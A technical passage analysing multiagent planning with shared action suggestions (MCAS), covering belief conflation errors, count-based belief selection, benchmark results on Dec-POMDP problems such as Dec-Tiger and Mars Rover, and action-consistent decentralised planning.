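If the coordinator has the wrong policy for a teammate, it may delete the teammate's true belief. The belief updates are also wrong if an agent departs from the joint action, as they are with full sharing. Asmar and Kochenderfer list both problems as topics for future research.

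If messages were free and reliable, the agents could also send their observations, which would give the coordinator the exact joint belief. In the tiger problem this would take less data, because an observation has two possible values while a suggestion has nine, with three actions for each agent. Suggestions can be useful when observations are large, such as camera images, or when the sender can't easily describe them. They also let people take part, which is one of Asmar and Kochenderfer's main reasons for studying them. But a person is unlikely to follow a policy that the coordinator knows exactly.

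### Without a coordinator

Asmar and Kochenderfer write that MCAS can also run without a coordinator. Every agent then receives all the suggestions, estimates the joint belief, chooses a joint action and performs its own part of that action. They say this often works about as well as a coordinator when the sets are small, but they do not report separate scores for it.

If every set contains only one belief, each agent knows all the local beliefs. All agents then compute the same joint belief and choose the same joint action, provided they break ties in the policy the same way. If a set contains several beliefs, the agents may choose different joint actions, because each knows its own belief exactly but has to guess its teammate's.

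This can happen after the first listen in Roth's version. Both agents suggest listening, so neither learns what the other heard. Each has two candidate beliefs for its teammate, 0.7 and 0.3, with equal counts, and picks one at random. An agent that heard the tiger on the left and picks 0.7 estimates a joint belief of 0.845 that the tiger is there, and opens the right door. If it picks 0.3, it estimates 0.5 and listens. The agents select different joint actions in about 60% of cases and open different doors in about 10% of all cases.

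A shared tie-breaking rule would not solve this. Suppose both agents always pick the candidate that favours the left, but agent 1 heard the tiger on the left and agent 2 heard it on the right. Agent 1 combines 0.7 with 0.7 and opens the right door, while agent 2 combines 0.3 with 0.7 and listens.

The mistake also carries over to later steps. Each agent assumes that the team performed the joint action that the agent itself selected, so it updates its sets incorrectly. A later suggestion may then match none of the beliefs in a set, and the published pseudocode does not handle an empty set. An agent could avoid this by allowing for every action its teammates might have taken, but then the sets would grow much faster.

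Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest some ways to agree on an action without a permanent coordinator. The agents could vote, or follow the agent with the fewest remaining candidates. They could also announce their choices after random delays and perform the joint action they received most recently.

### Conflation and the shared prior

In step 4, the coordinator combines beliefs by conflation. It multiplies the probabilities that the local beliefs assign to each state, then scales the results so that they add up to one:

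$$\hat b(s) = \frac{b^1(s)\prod_{j\neq 1}\hat b^{j}(s)}{\sum_{s'} b^1(s')\prod_{j\neq 1}\hat b^{j}(s')}$$

Hill (2011) developed this method in *Conflations of Probability Distributions* to combine results from independent experiments that measure the same quantity, such as a physical constant. If one source gives an event a probability of 1/3 and another 1/4, their conflation is 1/7. This is lower than either input because the method treats both as separate evidence against the event.

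Asmar and Kochenderfer prefer conflation to a weighted average because it needs no weights, gives more influence to confident beliefs and minimises the loss of Shannon information. Fox, Hill and Miller (2010), in *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity*, explain what this last property means. The information gained from an event of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, so an unlikely event is more informative. If two independent sources assign an event $A$ the probabilities $P_1(A)$ and $P_2(A)$, their combined information is $-\log_2 P_1(A)P_2(A)$. Replacing both with a single distribution $Q$ therefore loses

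$$\log_2 \frac{Q(A)}{P_1(A)P_2(A)}.$$

Conflation makes the largest such loss as small as possible. With a finite number of states, the largest loss always occurs at a single state, so only the ratios $Q(s)/(P_1(s)P_2(s))$ matter. If these ratios differ, moving probability away from the state with the highest ratio reduces the largest loss. The best $Q$ therefore has the same ratio at every state, which makes it proportional to $P_1(s)P_2(s)$.

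This proof assumes that the sources are independent. The local beliefs in a team are not, even if the agents' observations are independent given the state, because all the agents started from the same belief $b_0$. Suppose that the state stays fixed and that agent $i$'s observations have probability $L_i(s)$ in state $s$. Its local belief is then proportional to $b_0(s)L_i(s)$. The exact joint belief should include $b_0$ once:

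$$b(s) \propto b_0(s)\prod_{i=1}^n L_i(s) \propto \frac{\prod_{i=1}^n b^i(s)}{b_0(s)^{\,n-1}}$$

Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues derive the same correction in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022). Conflation leaves out the denominator, so it counts the starting belief $n$ times. The omission makes no difference if all states are equally likely at the start, because the denominator is then the same for every state.

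In other cases, the error can be large. If two agents believe that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.8 and neither has heard anything yet, conflation raises the probability to 0.94. With four agents, it rises to 0.996. The agents agree only because they began with the same belief, so their agreement does not justify the added confidence. Hill regards it as an advantage that combining identical distributions can produce a more confident one, since separate laboratories that agree do support each other.

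Now suppose that both agents listen once, with an accuracy of 0.7, and hear the tiger on the right. Each local belief in "left" falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

The exact joint belief is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3^2}{0.8 \times 0.3^2 + 0.2 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{0.072}{0.170} \approx 0.42,$$

whereas conflation gives

$$\frac{0.63^2}{0.63^2 + 0.37^2} \approx 0.75.$$

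The agents have heard enough to think the tiger is more likely on the right, but the conflated belief still gives the left a clearly higher probability.

This can change the team's action even if the coordinator has identified its teammate's belief correctly. With one step left, an agent with a local belief of 0.63 suggests listening. If it had heard the tiger on the left, its belief would be 0.90 and it would suggest opening the right door, so the coordinator can infer exactly what the agent heard from its suggestion to listen. But at the conflated belief of 0.75, opening the right door appears to have an expected reward of 2.2, compared with −2 for listening. The coordinator tells the team to open it, although both agents would have listened and the true expected reward of opening it is −20.4.

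The best-known alternatives to conflation have other weaknesses. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, describe two popular methods, linear and log-linear pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Log-linear pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it. With equal weights, the methods give these probabilities that the tiger is on the left:

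| What the two agents heard | Exact joint belief | Conflation | Log-linear pooling | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both heard "left" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One heard "left", the other "right" | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Both heard "right" | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Log-linear pooling counts the starting belief once, but it gives each agent's evidence half its proper weight. Koliander and colleagues point out that calculating the exact result generally requires more than the local beliefs, and may require the starting beliefs, the probabilities of the observations and any dependencies between them. Pooling is useful when this information is missing. The coordinator in MCAS already has the model and the starting belief, so in a problem with a fixed state it could divide by $b_0(s)^{n-1}$ with almost no extra computation.

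Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues prove that the difference between the exact result and the uncorrected product disappears as the shared prior becomes less informative, but does not shrink when the same data are divided among more agents. In one experiment, they divided 1,000 data points among several agents, which had to assign points to one of two classes with true proportions of 60% and 40%. Both methods did reasonably well when the assumed proportions were close to the true ones, but the uncorrected product became much less accurate when they were far off, while the exact rule was less affected.

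Counting an accurate prior twice often leaves the most likely class unchanged, so a test of classification accuracy may not reveal the error. A planner's choice of action also depends on the probability assigned to that class. For example, the tiger team opens a door at a probability of 0.94 but may need to listen at 0.80.

### When the state changes at random

Dividing by the starting belief is no longer exact in general if the state changes at random during the run. Suppose the agents make one observation, and the state then moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $T(s,s')$. The exact joint belief about $s'$ is proportional to

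$$\sum_s T(s,s')\,b_0(s)\prod_i L_i(s),$$

while the product of the local beliefs is proportional to

$$\prod_i \Big(\sum_s T(s,s')\,b_0(s)\,L_i(s)\Big).$$

Computing the exact belief requires combining the agents' evidence about the old state before the state changes. Each local belief has already averaged over the old states, and multiplying these averages does not give the average of the products.

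For example, suppose the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door. Two agents each hear it on the left with an accuracy of 0.9, and it then switches doors with probability 0.25. Each agent's local belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.9 before the possible switch and $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$ after it. If the agents combine their evidence before the possible switch, their joint belief is 0.988, which falls to 0.744 afterwards. Conflating the two local beliefs of 0.7 instead gives 0.845. Dividing by the starting belief doesn't change this result, because the starting belief is uniform.

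No other formula that uses only the starting belief and the current local beliefs can be correct in every case. The agents could also have reached 0.7 by hearing nothing before the move and a less reliable sound, with an accuracy of 0.7, after it, and then 0.845 would be exact. The same local beliefs can therefore require different joint beliefs.

The error grows with the number of agents. The correct joint belief cannot exceed 0.75, however many agents heard the tiger before it moved, because none of them knows whether it switched doors. But with five agents that each hold a belief of 0.7, conflation gives 0.986, because it treats the uncertainty about a single move as five separate uncertainties that average out.

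Researchers who combine data from sensor networks have studied the same problem. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, shows that two estimates with independent errors become correlated as soon as both sensors predict the next state, because the same random change affects both predictions. It also describes errors that arise when one sensor's data reach a third party by two routes and are counted twice. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous* (2021), on teams of robots that exchange data, uses the term "rumour propagation" for both kinds of repeated counting. MCAS avoids counting observations repeatedly, because agents update their local beliefs only with their own observations, but it still counts the starting belief and random changes repeatedly.

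*Comparison of Augmented State Track Fusion Methods for Non-full-rate Communication* (Govaers, Chong and colleagues, 2015) examines how to remove the shared part. Each sensor can divide its new estimate by its own prediction, which leaves only what it has learned since the last exchange. For systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, this is exact if the sensors combine their estimates after every observation. If they combine them less often, they need estimates of all the states since the last exchange.

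Agents in MCAS send suggestions after every observation, so an exact method is possible. However, the coordinator does not carry its joint belief estimate forward to the next step. Instead, at each step it conflates local beliefs that each cover the whole run, so repeated counting of the same information can build up.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested conflation separately by giving the team every agent's true local belief, and found little loss in most of their benchmark problems. But several of these problems start with all states equally likely, and in the tiger problem, opening a door makes them equally likely again. These tests are therefore easier for conflation than a problem with a strong starting belief and frequent random changes would be.

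### Selection by counts

When several estimates of the joint belief remain, the coordinator chooses the one with the highest count. Asmar and Kochenderfer intend the count to show how many different paths lead to a belief, but it does not include the probability of those paths.

Suppose agent 2 in the tiger problem listens twice with an accuracy of 0.85, and its suggestions rule nothing out. The starting belief has a count of 1, so the two beliefs after the first sound each have a count of 2. The second sound produces four histories with a count of 3, and two of these lead to the same belief:

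| What agent 2 heard | Its belief in "left" | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.970 | 3 | 0.3725 |
| One sound from each side | 0.5 | 6 | 0.255 |
| Right twice | 0.030 | 3 | 0.3725 |

The least likely belief has the highest count. Mixed sounds can occur in two orders, but each order is much less likely than two matching sounds.

This error happens to do little harm in the tiger problem. If the coordinator has heard one sound from each side, it estimates a joint belief of 0.5 and has the team listen, which is sensible because agent 2 is equally likely to favour either door. Choosing one of the two most likely beliefs instead would lead it to open a door, a mistake this rule can also cause with Roth's tree. If the coordinator has heard the tiger on the left twice, it estimates 0.970 and opens the right door, which would also be correct if agent 2 had heard the same.

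In other problems, unlikely observations can determine the choice. For example, a robot may listen for a person in a room with a microphone that registers either silence or one of five kinds of sound. Each kind has a probability of 0.036 if someone is there and 0.004 if the room is empty. If both cases are equally likely at first, the robot hears nothing 90% of the time, and any sound raises its belief that someone is there to 0.9. The five histories with a sound merge into one belief with a count of 10, while silence has a count of 2. So if the coordinator cannot tell from the robot's suggestion what the robot heard, it will assume that the robot heard a sound.

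The result even depends on how finely the designer classifies observations. If the microphone registered only "sound" or "silence", the counts would be equal, although the robot would have just as much information about the room.

With little extra work, the coordinator could replace the counts with probabilities by weighting each history as Roth's agents do. This would give the probabilities in the table, which would still leave out the coordinator's own observations. If the coordinator has heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that agent 2 has also heard it there twice is about 0.70, not 0.3725.

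Acting on a single candidate can be a mistake even when the probabilities are accurate. After one listen in Roth's version, a coordinator that heard the tiger on the left has two candidate joint beliefs, 0.845 and 0.5, with equal counts. It therefore has a 50% chance of selecting 0.845 and opening the right door, although both agents would listen under their own policies. If it chose the more likely candidate, it would always open the door. But Roth's calculation for the same two candidates showed that listening has the higher expected value.

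### Reconstructing the joint belief exactly

Asmar and Kochenderfer also describe an exact way to estimate the joint belief. Each belief in a teammate's set comes from a particular history of observations. The coordinator can store this history, combine it with its own observations and apply the ordinary joint belief update instead of conflation. This method counts the starting belief and each random change only once, and it remains exact even if the agents' observations depend on one another.

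The coordinator would have to store a joint belief for every combination of its teammates' histories, in addition to their local beliefs. If each teammate has 200 possible histories, the coordinator needs 200 joint beliefs and 200 local ones for one teammate, but 40,000 joint beliefs and 400 local ones for two. Asmar and Kochenderfer use conflation to avoid this growth, but this reason for using it is weaker with two agents, the team size in most of their tests.

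Merging histories makes exact reconstruction harder. When the state changes at random, two histories can produce the same local belief but different joint beliefs, as in the moving tiger example. The coordinator can then merge them without error only if their joint beliefs also match, so the number of histories may grow much faster than the number of distinct local beliefs.

With exact joint beliefs, the coordinator could also calculate the probability of each candidate given its own observations. It could then choose the joint action with the highest average value, as in Roth's Q-POMDP rule. Roth's agents must ignore their private observations to stay coordinated, but an MCAS coordinator can use its own because its teammates follow its decision.

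Asmar and Kochenderfer also suggest, for future work, choosing an action by regret minimisation across all the estimated joint beliefs. An action's regret at one candidate belief is how much less it is worth than the best action there. They do not specify a rule, but one option could be to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. After one listen in Roth's version, opening the right door has no regret if the joint belief is 0.845. If it is 0.5, opening the door is worth about 1.4 and listening 18.2, so the regret is 16.8. Listening has no regret at 0.5 and a regret of about 2.2 at 0.845, so the team would listen. This rule does not need the candidates' probabilities, but a very unlikely candidate can influence the decision as much as a likely one.

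## Measured losses when one candidate belief is chosen

An MCAS team can choose the wrong joint action because conflation distorts the joint belief, because a suggestion fits several beliefs, or because the coordinator picks the wrong one. Asmar and Kochenderfer compared four ways of supplying the centralised joint policy with a belief, and the differences between the scores show roughly where the team loses value:

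- In the MPOMDP baseline, the agents share all their observations and act on the exact joint belief.
- In MPOMDP-C, the team conflates every agent's true local belief, so any further loss comes from conflation.
- In MCAS-α, the coordinator infers its teammates' beliefs from the alpha-vector indices they send.
- In MCAS, it infers them from suggested joint actions.

Asmar and Kochenderfer computed the policies with SARSOP, an approximate POMDP solver that concentrates on beliefs a team would reach by acting well. Most of the policies converged before the solver's time limit, according to *Supporting Code for Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, the notes that their Stanford laboratory, SISL, published with the program. The scores come from the same set of simulations as those of the commander and the independent agents, and each has a 95% confidence interval. Runs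 of the wireless problem lasted 450 steps, longer than the others, and used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Problem | Agents | MPOMDP | MPOMDP-C | MCAS-α | MCAS | Best published score without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 13.5 |
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 108.5 | 108.5 | 108.5 | 108.5 | – |
| Dec-Tiger | 4 | 153.0 | 153.0 | 152.8 | 152.8 | – |
| Broadcast channel | 2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
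| Broadcast channel, with penalties | 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Meet 2×2 | 2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Meet 2×2, start in same row or column | 2 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Meet 2×2, random start | 2 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | – |
| Meet 3×3 | 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Meet 3×3, any cell | 2 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.1 | – |
| Meet 3×3, any cell | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | – |
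| Meet 27 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | – |
| Box pushing | 2 | 222.9 | 223.4 | 223.4 | 223.0 | 224.4 |
| Box pushing, missing observations | 2 | 204.3 | 203.4 | 203.2 | 199.8 | – |
| Wireless network | 2 | −152.8 | −152.8 | −152.8 | −153.0 | −167.1 |
| Wireless network, with penalties | 2 | −165.8 | −166.5 | −166.5 | −166.5 | – |
| Mars Rover | 2 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Mars Rover, random start | 2 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | – |
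| Mars Rover, random start | 3 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 23.8 | – |
| Mars Rover, random start, extra site | 2 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 18.0 | – |

In 15 of the 20 settings, MCAS scores within 5% of full sharing. Some of the small differences are noise. In ordinary box pushing, for example, conflation appears to improve on the exact joint belief by 0.5, but each score has a margin of error of more than 2.

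### Where the team loses value

In the two-agent tiger problem, MCAS scores 1.0 less than full sharing, which is within the margin of error for the difference. A small loss would be plausible, since an agent may suggest opening the right door at a belief of either 0.995 or 0.85. Sending an alpha-vector index instead of a suggested action doesn't help, because both beliefs have the same alpha vector. Opening a door resets the problem, so the best plan afterwards is the same for either belief.

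Conflation causes the whole loss in the 2×2 meeting problem with a random start and penalties for hitting walls. The score drops from 5.8 to 5.3 when the team conflates the true local beliefs, and is still 5.3 when the coordinator has to infer them. The coordinator always has only one candidate for its teammate's belief, so it cannot pick the wrong one. Counting the starting belief twice cannot explain the loss, because that belief is uniform.

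The likely cause is the uncertainty that the robots' own moves create. Each robot can tell whether there is a wall on its left or right, which reveals its column but not its row. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either row and tries to move up, which works 60% of the time. Both robots now believe with probability 0.8 that it is in the top row, as would a team that shared everything. Conflation raises the probability to 0.94, so the team may act as if the robot had reached the top row when it is still in the bottom one.

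A commander using only its own observations scores 4.5. Sharing observations adds 1.3 points with exact joint beliefs, but conflation loses 0.5 of that gain. Asmar and Kochenderfer's conclusion that conflation works about as well as exact joint beliefs in all their problems is therefore too generous for this one.

In the two-agent Mars Rover problem with a random start, the team loses nothing until the agents replace alpha-vector indices with actions. The score then falls 17%, from 23.9 to 19.8. The rules of the original problem may explain this drop. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) describes two rovers moving around a 2×2 grid. Each sees its own position and whether the team has already done an experiment there. Two sites need a sample from one rover, and the other two need both rovers to drill at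 once. Drilling at a site that needs a sample incurs a large penalty.

With a random start, the coordinator has to work out where its teammate is. If the teammate would suggest the same joint action from two different cells, the coordinator must pick one, and a wrong choice could lead the teammate to drill where it should have taken a sample. An alpha-vector index almost always identifies the teammate's belief, which avoids this problem.

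In Meet 27, a meeting problem on a grid with 27 cells, conflation and inference from indices together reduce the score from 2.2 to 2.0, and inference from actions reduces it to 1.6. These losses are large relative to the team's score, but small compared with the loss from not seeing the state, since a team whose members always saw each other's positions would score 6.3.

### Number of candidates and disagreement between them

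If every set contains only the teammate's true belief, MCAS chooses the same joint action as MPOMDP-C. A loss from sending actions must therefore come from steps at which several candidates remain, but it does not simply grow with the number of candidates. The following table compares the set sizes under MCAS with the loss from sending actions instead of indices. The average sizes come from an appendix to an earlier version of Asmar and Kochenderfer's paper.

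| Problem | Agents | Average set size | Average of the largest set in each run | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, missing observations | 2 | 78.0 | 192.1 | 3.4 (1.7%) |
| Wireless network | 2 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 0.2 (0.1%) |
| Meet 27 | 2 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 0.4 (20%) |
| Mars Rover, random start, extra site | 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 (13%) |
| Meet 3×3 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 (1.7%) |
| Mars Rover, random start | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 (17%) |
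| Mars Rover, random start | 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 (5.6%) |

In the box-pushing version, each observation has a 50% chance of going missing. The sets of candidate beliefs exceeded the cap of 200 in 87.8% of runs, so the coordinator had to merge beliefs that differed noticeably. It still lost much less than the coordinator of two rovers, which rarely had more than two candidates. The rover coordinator averaged 1.2 candidates, so if it never had more than two, it had to choose between them in only about a fifth of the steps.

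Percentage losses in score exaggerate the contrast between the two problems because they depend on where each problem's scoring starts. A fairer measure is the share of full sharing's advantage over a single commander that MCAS fails to achieve. This share is 55% for the two rovers and 18% for box pushing with missing observations. Both measures rank the problems in the same order.

Disagreement about the best action explains this pattern better than the number of candidates. Suppose the candidate joint beliefs $b_k$ have probabilities $p_k$ and the coordinator chooses joint action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$. Compared with a coordinator that knows which candidate is correct, its expected loss at this step is

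$$L = \sum_k p_k\Big[\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(b_k,\mathbf{a}) - Q(b_k,\hat{\mathbf{a}})\Big].$$

If the same action is best for every candidate, the loss is zero whether there are two candidates or 200. If two equally likely candidates require different actions, and the wrong action lowers the reward by 10, the coordinator loses 5 on average. The wireless problem is consistent with this, since a commander there does as well as a fully informed team, so the coordinator gains nothing from knowing which of 18 candidates is correct.

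The comparison across problems is only suggestive, because the problems also differ in their rewards and in how easily a team can recover from a mistake. A direct test would change only the number of candidates. For example, each rover could have three lamps that only it can see and that switch on or off at random at every step. The lamps would not affect the rewards, the rovers' movements or the policies. The coordinator would have up to eight times as many candidates, but no new disagreement about what to do. It should weight the candidates by probability, so that the lamps do not change the relative weights of the rovers' possible positions. If the score stayed the same, the number of candidates would not matter by itself.

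A second test could record $L$ at every step in the existing problems and check whether it predicts lost reward better than set size does. SISL's program makes part of this easy because it can repeat a run from a fixed random seed and display the exact joint belief for comparison.

Asmar and Kochenderfer expect better rules for selecting a belief to narrow the gap between MCAS and MCAS-α. It is hard to judge how much the current rule contributes to the gap, because their descriptions of it differ. The published pseudocode adds 1 to a candidate's count at each step, while the pseudocode in the earlier version multiplies the candidate's weight by the probability of the new observation. Both versions of the paper report the same scores. Even an ideal rule could not recover the whole loss, because a suggestion that fits two beliefs does not show which one the teammate holds.

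### Why the published scores are a poor yardstick

The best published Dec-POMDP scores come from teams that never communicate, whereas an MCAS team exchanges free and perfect messages at every step. The gap between 58.5 and 13.5 in the tiger problem therefore reflects the value of communication and is weak evidence of which planning method is better.

In some problems, the published policies leave almost no room for improvement. Teams that don't communicate match full sharing in the original 3×3 meeting problem and in ordinary box pushing, and come within 0.1 of it in the broadcast channel problem. MCAS also scores well on these problems, but the results cannot show that its agents benefit from communicating. They do show that a team can score this well without solving the Dec-POMDP, which may save a great deal of planning.

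Researchers have also implemented the same problems differently. One paper reports −140.4 for a silent team in the wireless problem, which is better than both full sharing in Asmar and Kochenderfer's version (−152.8) and a team that always sees the state (−143.6). No silent team could achieve that under the same rules, so Asmar and Kochenderfer list an older score of −167.1 instead. For the 2×2 meeting problem, the papers with the best scores don't give the starting positions. Asmar and Kochenderfer had to guess them by comparing each score with the value of full sharing, which no silent team should exceed.

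### Whether the benchmarks test the use of shared information

Asmar and Kochenderfer had to make some of the benchmarks harder. In the original 2×2 meeting problem, for example, the robots knew where they started and could hit walls without penalty, so both could keep moving towards the same corner. All five losses above 5% occurred in modified problems, so MCAS would have looked nearly lossless if they had tested only the original versions.

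Sinha and colleagues provide further evidence that the original problems are easier than they look. They computed policies for agents with very little memory by improving one agent's policy at a time. The most limited agents knew only the current time step and their latest observation. Over 100 steps without discounting, two such agents scored 252.6 in the original Mars Rover problem, compared with 253.9 for agents with three memory states. In box pushing, they scored 2,228.6, or 92% of the 2,421.3 that agents with four memory states scored. In the tiger problem, however, they scored −123.0, compared with 152.0 for agents with four memory states.

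The high scores prove that agents can do well in box pushing and Mars Rover without remembering their observations. The low score in the tiger problem is weaker evidence that agents need memory there, because Sinha and colleagues' method can get stuck at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even when a better one exists. Sinha and colleagues call for benchmarks in which agents need memory, not just larger ones. The random start in Asmar and Kochenderfer's rover problem is a step in this direction, because rovers can largely follow a fixed schedule of actions only if they know where they both begin.

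Researchers who train agents by trial and error have found similar weaknesses in their own benchmarks. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams in 37 scenarios, including simulated battles, shared kitchens and the card game Hanabi. Agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16 scenarios.

They also tested whether one agent's private information helps to predict a teammate's action. For agents $i$ and $j$ with histories $\tau^i$ and $\tau^j$, current observations $O^i$ and $O^j$, and $j$'s action $A^j$, they estimated the conditional mutual information

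$$I(\tau^i,O^i;A^j \mid \tau^j,O^j).$$

This is the information that agent $i$'s history and observation provide about $j$'s action beyond what $j$'s own history and observation provide. In 26 of the 37 scenarios, the estimate exceeded its average on randomly shuffled actions. The test is lenient because a scenario passes if the estimate is high enough for any agent under any training method, so some passes may be due to chance. Only one group of benchmarks, with three simple movement and communication tasks, passed all four tests in every scenario.

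These results describe what the trained agents did, and better agents might make more use of hidden information. Memory gave no significant advantage in Hanabi, for example, even though players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from others. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training methods, which failed to make good use of memory.

Needing memory is also different from needing a teammate's observations. Tessera and colleagues tested three existing battle scenarios in the style of SMACv2, a benchmark based on the game StarCraft, and memory helped in all three. But *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that in SMACv2 itself, agents with local observations did about as well as agents that saw the full state. A good benchmark for running a centralised policy locally needs a large gap in score between full sharing and the best silent policy. The modified problems with the largest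 losses have no published score for a silent team, so the size of that gap is unknown.

### Untested conditions

Asmar and Kochenderfer did not test lost or corrupted messages. If a suggestion were lost, the coordinator could keep all its candidates for that step and wait for the next suggestion. A corrupted suggestion could do more harm, because it might make the coordinator delete the teammate's true belief, which later suggestions cannot restore. An agent that missed the coordinator's reply would not know which action to take or which joint action to use in its next belief update.

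The MCAS experiments also did not test a coordinator with an inexact model of its teammates' policies. For a related problem, *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) proposes a framework in which an agent learns how reliable a source of suggestions is. MCAS has no such safeguard, and nobody knows how closely the coordinator's model of a teammate must match the real policy to maintain the reported scores.

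The experiments used at most four agents, and only the tiger problem had that many. Adding a third rover reduced the loss from 17% to 5.6%, perhaps because a joint action for three rovers has more possible values and so reveals more about the sender's belief. These results are too limited to predict the loss for a team of ten. Computing the centralised policies was already the main difficulty in these experiments, because the work grows exponentially with the number of agents.

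All the MCAS scores come from teams with a coordinator, so they don't include losses from coordination errors between agents that select beliefs separately. In the Mars Rover problem, such an error could leave one rover drilling alone at a site that needs both.

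## Checking that agents with different beliefs choose the same action

Agents that select joint actions separately can avoid coordination errors if they check beforehand that they will all select the same one. Vadim Indelman's research group at the Technion calls this condition action consistency. The agents' beliefs and the values they compute may differ, as long as the same joint action has the highest value for each agent. For example, after one listen in Roth's tiger problem, agents with local beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 disagree about where the tiger is, but for both beliefs the policy selects the joint action in which both agents listen.

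An agent can't see its teammate's belief, so it has to work out which beliefs the teammate might hold. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Rafaeli and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for two agents. Both start from the same belief, use the same model and know which actions the team has performed. Each lacks only the observations the other has not yet shared.

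### Verifying the choice without a message

In the basic algorithm, VerifyAC, agent 1 takes three steps:

1. It finds the best joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for its own local belief.
2. It lists every sequence of unshared observations that agent 2 may have. For each, it computes the local belief agent 2 would hold and checks that $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is also best there.
3. It lists every sequence of unshared observations that agent 1 itself might have, as far as agent 2 knows, and makes the same check.

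If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ passes every check, agent 1 performs its part without sending a message.

Step 2 shows that agent 2 prefers $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, but agent 1 still needs step 3 because agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 has seen. If other observations would have led agent 1 to a different action, agent 2 could not be sure that they agree and would start to exchange data, which might change the choice. Each agent's step 2 is the same calculation as the other's step 3, so both reach the same conclusion.

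In the tiger problem, listening passes every check after the first listen. After the second listen, an agent's belief may be 0.845, 0.5 or 0.155, and each leads to a different joint action, so the check fails.

When the check fails, agent 1 sends some of its observations if its own possible observations lead to different choices, or if every belief agent 2 might hold would lead to one action and agent 1 favours another. Agent 1 never has to request data, since agent 2 discovers the same problem and sends its observations unasked. The agents then repeat the check. In the worst case they share everything, which makes their beliefs identical. Kundu and colleagues call the whole procedure EnforceAC.

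An action passes the strict test only if no observation that either agent might have made would change the choice. Private observations therefore don't affect the team's choices until an agent shares them, much as in Roth's method. The two methods can select the same action. If rewards depend only on states and actions, and the agents compare fixed sequences of actions, the value of a sequence at an average belief is the average of its values at the individual beliefs. The belief based on common information alone is an average of the possible local beliefs, so a sequence that is best at all of them is also best at the common belief. The methods still differ in when agents communicate. Roth's agents communicate when they expect a message to improve the next action by more than the penalty for sending it, whereas these agents communicate when their choices might differ.

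### Accepting a probable agreement

A single unlikely observation can make the strict test fail. The relaxed version, R-VerifyAC, adds up the probabilities of the observation sequences that favour each joint action:

$$C(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{z:\ \mathbf{a}\text{ is best given }z} \Pr(z \mid \text{common information}).$$

The agent computes this total once for agent 2's possible observations and once for its own. Its preferred action passes the check if, in each calculation, that action has either the highest total or a total above $1-\varepsilon$, where the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. If the action fails, the agent sends data.

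The threshold has no effect when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or less. An action with more than half the probability has the highest total anyway, so at most one action can pass. An agent that prefers any other action will send a message, so the agents can't silently choose different actions. This can happen when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, two actions with totals of 0.55 and 0.45 in both calculations would pass, and two agents that prefer different ones would both stay silent.

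Kundu and colleagues also use $C(\bar{\mathbf{a}})$ from step 2 as the probability, from agent 1's point of view, that the agents agree, but this total leaves out what agent 1 has observed. After one listen in the tiger problem, the probability that agent 2 heard the tiger on the left is 0.5 given only the common information, and 0.58 given that agent 1 heard it there too. The test has to use only the common information so that both agents compute the same totals, but agent 1 should also use its own observation to judge how likely they are to agree.

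### Results in simulation and with robot data

Kundu and colleagues first simulated two robots searching a disaster area for victims. The robots move on a grid, and each observes only the cell it occupies. The reward is negative entropy, a measure of how certain the belief is: it is lowest when every cell is equally likely to contain a victim or not, and reaches zero when the belief is certain. The robots chose a new joint action at each of 200 steps, and each could send a message at every step. These are the results of the conference version for a search that starts with maximum uncertainty:

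| Possible directions | Method | Steps with different choices | Messages | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No communication | 181 | 0 | 1.3 s |
| 4 | Share at every step | 0 | 400 | 1.3 s |
| 4 | EnforceAC | 0 | 238 | 12.4 s |
| 8 | No communication | 194 | 0 | 3.6 s |
| 8 | Share at every step | 0 | 400 | 3.5 s |
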